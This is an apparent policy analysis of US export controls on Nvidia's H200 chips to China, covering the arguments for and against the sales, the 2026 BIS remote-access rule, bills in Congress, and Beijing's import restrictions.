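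Nvidia said it had found no resulting errors in its published financial statements, according to Open Magazine's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses* (2026), so there is no particular reason to doubt the $2.4 billion figure. But ABC News reports that Nvidia is also re-examining certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan to see whether they complied with US rules and whether its accounts need to reflect any problems it finds. Controlled products include high-end AI chips.

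The late report, a 10-Q, also matters because it is where Nvidia would normally explain any loss from the H200 halt. Like the H20 ban of 2025, the halt could leave Nvidia with a loss on unusable stock if it still owns many of the chips reported to be in Hong Kong, or has ordered more for Chinese customers. Nvidia plans to file the report within the five-day extension that the rules allow, which runs to 9 December.

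## The case for selling China older chips

Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 while Jensen Huang was out of office, but he still supports the sales. On 1 December 2026, soon after his reinstatement, he told members of the House of Representatives that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Trump administration officials have made a similar argument since July 2025, when they were preparing to allow sales of the slower H20 to China again.

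Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers will build AI on some chip, whatever the United States does. If they use Nvidia's, they will write software that ties them to Nvidia, and their money will not go to Huawei, the Chinese company that makes the main rival chips. The United States stays ahead because it keeps the newest chips for itself and its allies, and the sales pay for American research and earn the Treasury a fee. Nvidia has an obvious financial interest in this argument, but some independent analysts accept parts of it.

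### China's alternatives to Nvidia

Huang made the case at length in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argued the other side. Patel asked whether it would be dangerous for a Chinese company to have the chips to train a model like Mythos first. Anthropic, the American company that developed Mythos, had held it back from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software.

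Huang replied that China has them already. He said Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, which was "abundantly available in China". Chinese factories use an older manufacturing process, 7-nanometre, than Nvidia's suppliers do, but Huang considers the resulting chips roughly equal to Hopper, the generation on which developers had trained most current models. China has electricity to spare, and Huang asked why its companies couldn't make up for slower chips by connecting four or ten times as many. He also said that China has half the world's AI researchers, and that better algorithms now improve performance far more than better transistors do.

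US officials came to a similar view by looking at Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 of the company's Ascend 910C processors. Trump approved the H200 after concluding that Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance, according to a person familiar with the discussions cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Officials reportedly found that CloudMatrix performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses 72 Blackwell chips, less than a fifth as many. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) disputed the assessment in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

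Even if the two systems are equal, the argument depends on how many Huawei can build. Officials thought Huawei could increase production much faster than they had previously estimated, according to Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei*. Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips. But he also said that the United States has 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that China has plenty of it.

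He can hold both views because he thinks China has long had enough computing power to do the things Americans fear, so more chips would change little. Patel thinks every extra chip helps, because a company can use it to train a better model or run more copies of one, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. If Patel is right, each shipment of H200s carries some risk even though China already has chips of its own.

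### CUDA and the cost of leaving it

CUDA is the software that programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's chips. An H200 contains thousands of small arithmetic units, and someone has to decide how to divide a calculation among them and when to fetch the data. CUDA provides a programming language for this, libraries of ready-made code for common operations such as multiplying large tables of numbers, and tools for finding errors. Nvidia has been refining it for nearly two decades, according to Just Security. Most AI researchers rarely write CUDA code themselves. They use a framework such as PyTorch, which calls CUDA's libraries for them.

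Suppose a Chinese company runs its model on H200s and wants to move to Huawei's chips. Its PyTorch code may need few changes if Huawei supports all the same operations. But to save time and money, the company has probably also written some kernels, which are small programs that run directly on the chip. Its engineers would have to rewrite these for Huawei's hardware, make them fast again, and check that the model gives the same answers. Whenever something failed, they would have to work out whether the fault was in their own code or in Huawei's. Huang emphasized this last problem to Patel, saying that developers want to be able to trust the computer so that they only have to look for their own mistakes.

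Huang also said that Nvidia's engineers often make a customer's model run 1.5, two or three times as fast on the same chips by tuning it. If a company with 10,000 chips lost a twofold gain by switching away from Nvidia, it would need 20,000 chips of the same rated speed to do the same work until its own engineers had tuned its model equally well.

Developers also want their software to run on many machines. Several hundred million Nvidia graphics processors are in use, Huang says, and every large cloud company rents them out. A program written for Huawei's chips can run on far fewer machines, which gives the next developer a reason to choose CUDA as well.

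Huang also worries about customers outside China. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models, which anyone can download and run, and he says these are built on Nvidia's technology. If Chinese developers tuned them for Huawei's chips instead, a company in the Middle East or Africa that wanted to run them would have a reason to buy from Huawei. Huang told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei first.

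Patel doubted that CUDA has this much hold, pointing out that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang answered that this takes a lot of work. That is surely true, but approved H200 buyers such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have the resources to do it. A start-up or a university laboratory would find it much harder to leave CUDA. Some of these smaller developers might have rented the licensed chips from Alibaba or Tencent, so the sales could have kept them on CUDA even if the big companies learned to use other chips as well.

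Patel also asked why chips should be different from electric cars and smartphones. Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years, and Chinese companies still built successful rivals. Huang answered that a driver can switch to another make of car overnight, whereas a developer who switches chips has to redo years of software. The distinction is reasonable, but it only shows that switching is slow. A Chinese government willing to pay for the work could still get developers to switch.

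### Taking customers from Huawei

Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, has argued that American chip exports slow down companies like Huawei by reducing their revenue, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Chip companies spend heavily on a design before they sell the first chip, so a company with fewer sales has less to spend on its next design. It also learns less from customers about problems with its chips.

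Huang points to what happened when Nvidia lost the Chinese market. In October 2025 he said the company had gone "from 95% market share to 0%" in China (Fortune, 2025). By the time he spoke to Patel six months later, Huawei had had a record year and several other Chinese chip companies had gone public. This is consistent with the US controls having helped them. But demand for AI chips was also growing very fast, and Beijing was supporting its own manufacturers, so Huawei might have had a record year anyway.

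An H200 sale reduces Huawei's revenue only if the buyer would otherwise have bought from Huawei. If Huawei is already selling every chip it can make, the sale just adds to China's supply.

The plan also depended on Beijing allowing the purchases, and the officials behind it soon doubted that Beijing would. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who backed the H200 decision, said on 12 December 2025, four days after Trump's announcement, that China was rejecting the chips. In an interview quoted by Advisor Perspectives (2025), he said that the administration had hoped to take market share from Huawei by selling "not the best but lagging chips", but that the Chinese government had "figured that out". Other officials took Beijing's reluctance as a sign that they were right about the effect of the sales. They may be right, but Nvidia cannot win customers from Huawei with chips that China keeps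 out.

### How old the chips should be

No defender of the sales wants to give China equal access to American chips. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. He told Patel that "nobody is advocating all or nothing". But supporters disagree about how good the exported chips should be.

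The most generous policy would be to sell China nearly everything. According to Bloomberg Government, the administration considered this as a way to flood the Chinese market and overwhelm Huawei. The policy follows from the argument about Huawei, since the better Nvidia's chips are, the fewer customers Huawei will keep. But it would also give up much of the American lead in hardware, and Sacks rejected it for that reason. The Daily Wire quotes him as saying that selling China the newest chips would give it "too much of an advantage". Huang's position is closer to selling nearly everything. Nvidia had pushed to export a version of Blackwell before the administration settled on the H200, and in December 2026 Huang said the company would "of course comply" if the government wanted 25% of Blackwell sales as well, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*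 (Cameron, 2026).

Lutnick described a much more cautious policy in July 2025, while defending sales of the H20. He called it Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and said the United States should stay "one step ahead of what they can build, so they keep buying our chips", Quartz reports. The aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Under this policy, how advanced the exported chips can be depends on how good Chinese chips are. The exports add little to what China could make itself, so the security risk is low, but buyers also have little reason to prefer them. China turned away from the H20 later that year.

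Selling chips about one generation old is a middle position between the two. White House officials wanted to keep approved Chinese buyers roughly 18 months behind the best technology, according to *The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti, 2025). Under this approach, the limit rises with American progress as Nvidia releases new chips. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Albergotti quotes, supported the decision as a return to the "Sliding Scale" that the United States had used for technology exports for decades. Thompson thought the existing controls were failing because Huawei could still build systems for training large models, though inefficiently, while Nvidia lost the revenue.

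The 25% arrangement followed this middle policy. In January 2026 the H200 was one generation behind Blackwell but far better than anything Lutnick had proposed selling the summer before. Patel estimated that Huawei's 910C had between a third and a half of the H200's speed and memory, and Huang replied only that Chinese companies use twice as many chips. Officials still used an argument from the cautious policy, saying that Huawei's systems were already comparable. But they were comparing whole systems, and the H200 was well ahead of Huawei's individual chips.

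But the January rule's limits stay the same when Nvidia releases a new generation. With Vera Rubin now shipping, the H200 is two generations old, yet the B200 is still far above the limits. To keep Chinese buyers 18 months behind, BIS would have to keep raising the limits. If it leaves them unchanged and Chinese chips improve, the policy will gradually become the one Lutnick described in 2025.

### The money

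Huang told the House that Trump had first asked for 50% of the proceeds from H200 sales. Huang suggested 15% and accepted when Trump decided on 25%. According to Cameron, Huang said he would have liked a lower figure but called the chance to compete in China "a big gift", and he estimated that the market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year.

In December 2025, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence gave a lower estimate of $10 billion a year in H200 sales to China, provided that Beijing let the chip in. A 25% charge on that would be $2.5 billion. Thompson worried that export controls take away revenue that American companies spend on research, but $10 billion is only about 2% of Nvidia's annual revenue at its latest quarterly rate. The research argument is much stronger at $100 billion, which would be more than a fifth, but the H200 alone probably could never have earned that much.

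The fee also weakens the research argument, because Nvidia cannot spend the money it pays the government on research. Axios made this point about the earlier 15% charge, arguing that if more revenue helps Chinese companies develop faster, taking revenue from American companies should slow American development.

Some officials also had a diplomatic reason. Lutnick was still resisting tighter chip controls in November 2026 because he thought they would start a trade war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*.

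### What has to be true

The case for the H200 sales depends on several claims about the world that could turn out to be wrong:

- Chinese companies that cannot buy H200s get nearly as much computing power from Chinese chips, and do not simply go without.
- Huawei has chips to spare, so that it loses a sale when Nvidia makes one.
- Companies that buy H200s keep developing on CUDA and put less work into software for Chinese chips.
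- The exports are too few and too old to narrow the American lead by much.
- Beijing allows enough imports for the sales to have any effect.

These arguments are hard to reconcile. White House officials told Albergotti that too few H200s would reach China to matter, but the sales could hurt Huawei only if they were large. Cameron reports that BIS later approved nearly 580,000 H200s, which looks more like an attempt to win the market than a token amount.

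Patel also asked Huang how Nvidia could expect to beat Huawei because its chips were so much better, while claiming that China would do the same things without them. Huang said that people without a better choice will take the only one they have. This explains why Chinese companies buy from Huawei, but not how much less they can do with its chips. To the extent that they prefer the H200 for its speed, buying it gives them more computing power. Huang's best reply is that they prefer it mainly because it is easier to program. In that case, the sales could keep developers on CUDA while adding relatively little to China's computing power.

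## The case for selling China none

Opponents of the H200 sales think the United States should not sell China AI chips of that class at any price. They include members of both parties in Congress, the AI company Anthropic and researchers at several policy institutes. On 4 December 2025, four days before Trump announced the sales, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act. For 30 months, it would have required the Commerce Department to refuse licences for any chip better than those China could already buy. Congress had not passed it when BIS allowed the sales in January.

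That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit if they had fewer chips, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, as Nvidia does. The opponents' argument should therefore be judged on its merits.

### What Chinese developers are short of

An AI developer needs researchers, data, electricity and chips. Huang told Patel that China has half the world's AI researchers and electricity to spare, which he meant as a reason to worry less about chips. Opponents of the sales see it as a reason to worry more. If Chinese companies have plenty of everything else, chips limit what they can build, and an extra chip is worth more to them than to a company that is also short of engineers or power.

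Opponents argue that chips still matter even if, as Huang claims, better algorithms now matter more than better transistors. Researchers find better algorithms by trying many ideas on small models and scaling up the few that work. Each trial uses computing power, so a laboratory with fewer chips can test fewer ideas.

Some Chinese executives agree that chips are the problem. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company had never been short of money and that its difficulty was the embargo on advanced chips. Chinese companies' behavior is better evidence than such statements. They rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Thailand, and smugglers risk prison to bring others into China. The companies may be doing this partly to keep using CUDA, but they would still have little reason to go to such trouble if usable computing power were "abundantly available" at home, as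 Huang put it.

Beijing kept out most of the chips that opponents of the sales say China badly needs, which is harder for them to explain. The government may have accepted slower progress in AI to help its own chip industry, even if Chinese companies wanted the chips.

### What Chinese factories can make

The opponents' case depends more on how many chips China can produce than on the quality of each chip. Kessler, who oversees BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. His agency later approved nearly 580,000 H200s. Huawei's output has grown since his testimony, and officials raised their estimates before Trump's decision. But even if Huawei had made twice as many chips in a year as Kessler's maximum, the approved H200s would have outnumbered them.

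Chris McGuire, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's 2025 chips together had about 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's. He expected that figure to fall because Nvidia was improving its chips and increasing production faster. In its September 2025 roadmap, Huawei planned to release its first chip with roughly the H200's processing performance in late 2027.

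Shortages of chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory hold back Chinese production of AI chips. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and the Netherlands does not let it sell them to China. Chinese factories print the same layers in several passes with older machines, which is slower and ruins more chips. High-bandwidth memory is stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Buying H200s would get around both shortages, because the processor is made in Taiwan's best factories and the memory is already attached.

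The Institute for Progress, a Washington research institute, argued that Chinese companies could use H200s to build supercomputers approaching the best American ones, though at a higher cost. On this view, the H200's age gives little protection because a buyer with enough money can make up for it by buying more chips. Huang makes the same point about Huawei's chips when he says that China can connect more of them. The argument applies better to the H200, because a buyer could have bought hundreds of thousands of them.

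### Civilian buyers and military users

The January rule barred military users, but opponents doubt that anyone can enforce the ban in China. Two of the approved buyers, Alibaba and Tencent, rent out computing power, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work when asked. The US Defense Department put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, a year before the rule, although Tencent says it does not belong there.

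The BIS conditions rely heavily on what the buyer reports. Suppose Tencent lists a logistics company as a remote user, and the company plans supply routes for the army. Tencent may not know, because the chip runs the same calculations for parcel deliveries as for military supplies. An American official reading the list would be even less likely to find out.

Models are harder to control than chips. BIS restricted whom a chip buyer could share a model's weights with, but anyone with access to the weights can copy the file in minutes, and no one can tell from the weights which chips were used to train the model. If a Chinese company published a model trained on H200s, China's armed forces could download it.

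Huang has argued that the Chinese military would avoid American technology because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. That risk is a good reason not to build weapons around future deliveries, but a weaker reason not to use chips already in a Chinese data centre, which keep working whatever Washington does later.

Some of the danger comes from civilian buyers. A company could train a model as good at hacking as Mythos for ordinary commercial reasons. If the model itself is the risk, screening customers would not remove it. This is the opponents' best argument for banning sales to the whole country, though such a ban would also cover Chinese developers who would never have worked with the army.

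### The tariff and the security risk

A tax can reduce harm by making a harmful product expensive enough that people buy less of it. The 25% tariff probably did little to reduce purchases, because the approved buyers include some of China's richest companies and Nvidia could absorb part of the cost. The volume cap and the licences limited the number of chips sold. The tariff is also the same whether a buyer uses a chip to recommend videos or to help design a missile.

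In August 2025, members of both parties had already objected to the 15% charge on H20 sales. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, warned that it would give the government a reason to grant licences. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, said it would signal to China and to US allies that American security was negotiable for the right fee.

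Krishnamoorthi's objection is the stronger of the two because the sums involved are small. If Nvidia had shipped every approved H200 at the illustrative price of $30,000 each, the tariff would have raised little more than $4 billion. The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, so officials would hardly approve a dangerous export for that money alone. But a president can present such a fee as a win for taxpayers, and other companies may conclude they can bargain over security rules too.

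### Renting chips abroad

A ban on sales would achieve much less if Chinese companies could rent the same or better chips in other countries, as they generally could until November 2026. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer in Beijing could therefore train a model on Blackwell chips in Malaysia that it could not legally import.

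In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, even if the chips were going to another country. But a company such as ByteDance could rent the same chips from a Malaysian data centre without anyone needing a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows this gap. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer chips when the supplier knows they will go into a data centre serving certain foreign customers, but it does not redefine renting as an export. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI throughout, following an executive order that replaced the older term.

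The restrictions depend on where the customer is headquartered or has its ultimate parent company. They cover customers from Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, a group of more than 20 that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and they apply to data centres in any foreign country. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries, but the text mainly targets data centres elsewhere that serve those countries' companies.

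A licence is required only when the computing power is "significant", meaning above 12 million units of total processing performance (about 760 H200s or 330 B200s). An operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing the chips between buildings, because the rule adds together data centres that share work and data over a network, as Morrison Foerster explain. The rule also covers chips inside foreign-made servers, whereas for many other products, US export rules ignore American parts if they make up a small enough share of a foreign product's value.

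The threshold is far below what the H200 licences allow. An approved Chinese company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 H200s, with a combined score of about 1.6 billion. That would let it install in China about 130 times as much computing power as a foreign data centre could rent to Chinese customers without a licence. The rule's stated reason for the limit is that such computing power could support work on weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Opponents of the H200 sales could say the same of the chips BIS had approved for China. Supporters can reply that those chips came with a licence and conditions, whereas nobody had to apply for permission to rent out chips abroad.

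The rule also lets BIS approve sales. The agency will consider applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that still applies to chips for a Chinese company's own data centres abroad.

### Who has to check the customers

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. This includes finding out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls the customer, directly or through other companies. A Singaporean firm with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese. Failing to ask does not protect operators, because "knowledge" in US export rules includes awareness that something is very likely.

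The duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre buys them for Japanese customers and later starts providing significant computing power to a Chinese company, the owner or operator needs a licence at that point.

One exemption, for "commercial recommender systems", is especially useful to Chinese internet companies. These systems, which need no licence, choose the products or videos that a shopping site or social network shows each user. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest for TikTok and also develops general AI models. The exemption depends on how the chips are used, which outsiders can rarely see, so an operator would have to make sure that ByteDance was not using chips it had rented to rank videos to train a language model.

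A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion to China and other barred destinations higher than normal in these countries. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, but they must still follow the restrictions on serving Chinese customers.

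The table applies the rule to some invented cases.

| Case | New licence requirement? |
| --- | --- |
| A Japanese data centre buys 500 H200s to rent to a Chinese AI developer | No, below the threshold |
| It buys 1,000 H200s for the same customer | Yes |
| It puts 500 in each of two linked data centres | Yes, because the rule counts them together |
| It uses all 1,000 only to recommend products for a Chinese shopping site | No, exempt use |
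| A Malaysian company buys 100 H200s for Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the country |
| An American cloud company buys 1,000 for its Malaysian data centre and serves no Chinese customers | No, but the exporter must report the shipment |
| A Chinese developer uses 1,000 H200s in a data centre in Texas | No, because the chips stay in the United States |

The last case is a large gap. Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. (This Patel is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster who interviewed Huang.)

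The rule also tightens checks on contract chip factories. The factories must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI processor unless the customer can show otherwise, which is meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering one through a front company. A July 2026 letter to Kessler, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), complained of a loophole in these checks that might be letting advanced chips reach Beijing. The new rule gives chip designers in restricted countries fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

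### When the rule took effect

BIS dated its announcement 15 November 2026, and the rule went on public display the next day. Under its text, the rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 19 November. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reported instead that it took effect immediately.

Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Johnson describes the 90 days as applying to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but sellers have no general grace period. Qualifying shipments already on their way had only 30 days. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives that deadline as 21 December because the thirtieth day is a Saturday.

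Under the rule, an operator that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". BIS could then stop it from buying more American chips, which is a serious threat to a growing company but a lesser one to a company that already has all the chips it needs.

### The cost to Nvidia

The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue. The lower figure is 18 times the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in its best quarter. If the estimate is even roughly right, Chinese demand was worth far more to Nvidia through foreign data centres than through the 25% arrangement, and a ban on H200 sales alone would have left most of that demand unaffected.

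The estimate assumes that Nvidia cannot sell the chips to other buyers, which may be too pessimistic because the company had more orders for its newest chips than it could fill. Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter, published a day after the rule became public, also beat analysts' expectations, so its managers evidently did not expect a sudden collapse. The company had strongly opposed the Biden administration's earlier worldwide licensing scheme but declined to comment on the new rule, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

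Companies around Nvidia were affected quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. The server makers Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Some data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Unlike the Jefferies estimate, this figure counts the business of companies that rent out chips, and it may cover several years of contracts.

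### Bessent against Lutnick

The Commerce Department would normally write a rule like this one, but its Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Agencies rarely disclaim their own rules so openly, and the wording drew attention to a dispute between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

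Bessent had made the dispute public on 13 November, when he said that four government agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed, the Nvidia partner under investigation, on a trade blacklist but that the Commerce Department had not. The Jerusalem Post cites a Washington Post report that Trump had told Lutnick three times to pursue more chip restrictions and that Lutnick had resisted each time. According to AsiaOne, senior White House officials had discussed removing Lutnick, but Trump said on 16 November that he had no plans to do so.

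In its defence, the Commerce Department said it had acted against Megaspeed by other means. In a joint statement with the Justice Department, quoted by Tang, it said it had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. None of this explains why the department did not also use the blacklist, which would have bound every American supplier.

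Trump declined to take sides. According to AsiaOne, he told reporters that one of the two men wanted good relations with China, that the other wanted a "blowup", and that both views were acceptable. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day.

Days after prevailing on remote access, Bessent said that older Nvidia chips bound for China needed no further restrictions. He and Lutnick disagreed about how hard to pursue chips that reached Chinese companies without a licence, but neither was trying to end the licensed sales, as those who oppose all chip sales want.

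Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters the rule would affect China much more than blacklisting one company. She also thought the revelations about Huang had damaged the argument for selling chips to China, because he had been one of its main advocates. They may well have damaged it politically, but his conduct does not affect whether the sales weaken Huawei.

### The bills in Congress

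Members of Congress want to put tighter controls into law, partly because BIS can reverse its own rules. None of the main bills on remote access, licence review or chip tracking had become law by early December 2026.

The bill on remote access has made the most progress. Michael Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025, and the House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. The November rule works through controls on the chips, so BIS has only indirect power over an operator that never buys or transfers another chip. The bill would give BIS direct authority by extending export controls to remote access. The Senate had not passed it, and Nanos and colleagues still listed it on 4 December among the legislation to come.

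A second proposal would let Congress review licences for advanced AI chips bound for China. A House committee approved one version, the AI Overwatch Act, by 42 votes to 2 in January, and senators were pursuing similar legislation in November. The proposal is modelled on the law on arms sales, which requires the administration to notify Congress of a large sale and gives members a fixed time to object. If the president vetoes the objection, Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. Congress has never blocked an arms sale through this process. The review would probably do more to make licences public than to stop them.

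Other bills would have the Commerce Department track AI chips after export. One method uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question, and only that chip can produce the right answer. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

10 ÷ 2 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres away.

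Several servers can narrow the area further. This could expose a chip that has moved from Malaysia to Shanghai, but not a Chinese customer using a chip in Malaysia over a network. It would also not affect an H200 that Nvidia had legally shipped to Beijing. The tracking proposals were still before the Senate in mid-November, according to Tang.

Senators also want to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. Opponents of the H200 sales consider this as important as blocking the chips, because a ban on American chips becomes less effective as Chinese factories catch up.

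All of these bills will lapse unless they pass both chambers before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors often try to attach such measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Senators did this in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before Chinese ones. Microsoft, which stood to benefit as a large buyer of Nvidia's chips, supported the act, but negotiators dropped it from the final text. By mid-October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own version of the next defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

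## Why Beijing restricted the chips it was allowed to buy

While members of Congress were trying to stop H200 sales to China, the Chinese government itself was keeping most of the chips out. It also kept objecting to American export controls. In November 2026 its foreign ministry again accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far, according to the state-run Global Times (*China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions*, 2026).

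Beijing can want US export controls lifted and still want Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. It objects to another government deciding what those companies may buy. The 25% arrangement left that decision to Washington, which still withheld Blackwell chips and could stop issuing H200 licences at any time.

Beijing does not appear to have published any rule on the H200. Nearly everything known about its restrictions comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, Bloomberg, the Financial Times and The Information. Tom's Hardware's *China weighs import limits on Nvidia's H200 after US export rules relaxed* reported that officials were expected to use "window guidance", meaning informal instructions to companies. They had already used it in 2025 to steer companies away from Nvidia. Such guidance is easy to reverse without announcing a policy change. It is also hard to challenge at the World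 Trade Organization, whose rules generally forbid import quotas.

### The customs block and the first approvals

By 9 December 2025, the day after Trump's announcement, Chinese regulators were discussing how to limit access to the H200, according to Reuters' *Beijing to Limit Use of Nvidia H200 Chips* (2025), which cites the Financial Times. One proposal was to cap each company's Nvidia purchases in proportion to its purchases of Chinese chips. Another was to keep H200s out of sensitive industries such as finance and energy. The reports did not name the agency behind either proposal.

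In early January, Chinese officials asked some technology companies to pause their H200 orders, according to Reuters' *China Asks Tech Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia H200 AI Chips* (2026). Bloomberg then reported that Beijing would soon allow purchases for commercial use while still barring the armed forces, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026).

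The strictest instructions came in the same week as the American rule. Chinese customs authorities told customs agents that H200s could not enter the country, according to *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, a Reuters story in The Standard. On 13 January, officials also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary. One source called this "basically a ban for now". The officials gave no reasons and did not say how long the restrictions would last, though they were discussing exceptions for university research.

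Two weeks later Beijing approved the purchase of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to four Reuters sources cited in The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*. DeepSeek also received approval, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek reportedly gets China's approval to buy NVIDIA's H200 AI chips*. But a fifth Reuters source said the terms were so restrictive that customers were not placing orders, and Huang said Nvidia had received no orders from these companies.

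It is unclear what the terms were. Reuters' sources said on 28 January that officials were still deciding. The next day the regulatory news service MLex reported a fixed 70:30 ratio between Nvidia and Chinese chips, in MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026). If the ratio applied to the number of chips, a purchase of 400,000 H200s would have required the three companies to buy

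400,000 × 30 ÷ 70 ≈ 171,000 Chinese chips.

That is close to 200,000, the upper limit Kessler had given for Huawei's output in all of 2025. Such a rule would have guaranteed Chinese chipmakers a very large market, but buyers might have struggled to find enough chips to comply.

### Delays on both sides

Washington also contributed to the delay that followed. By early February the US State Department was holding up licences and pressing for tighter conditions, according to *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, an analysis of the Chinese debate by Georgetown University students Wang and Delach. Late that month, Nvidia said the US government had approved only small amounts and that the company did not know whether China would admit them, Axios reported in *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026). The Financial Times reported in early March that Nvidia had stopped making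 H200s for China. By 17 March Nvidia had orders from many customers and was restarting production.

By May the United States had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, and Beijing was the main obstacle. After meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing that month, Trump said the Chinese government had decided against the purchases because "they want to develop their own" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*). Trump may have learned this directly from Xi, but he also had a reason to blame someone else for the lack of sales.

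### Limited imports from July

Beijing began to relent in July, when it planned to let some of the largest AI companies buy a small number of H200s, according to Liu's article in The Information, *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia*. Liu writes that Beijing had not previously given companies permission. This contradicts the reports of approvals in January, unless those approvals never took practical effect, as Reuters' fifth source had suggested.

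AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that the new limits could keep the total under 200,000 chips, and that officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and to prefer Chinese chips for inference, which means running finished models. Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) reports that buyers also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Trivium China (2026), a research firm that follows Chinese policy, thought Trump could claim a win while Beijing conceded little.

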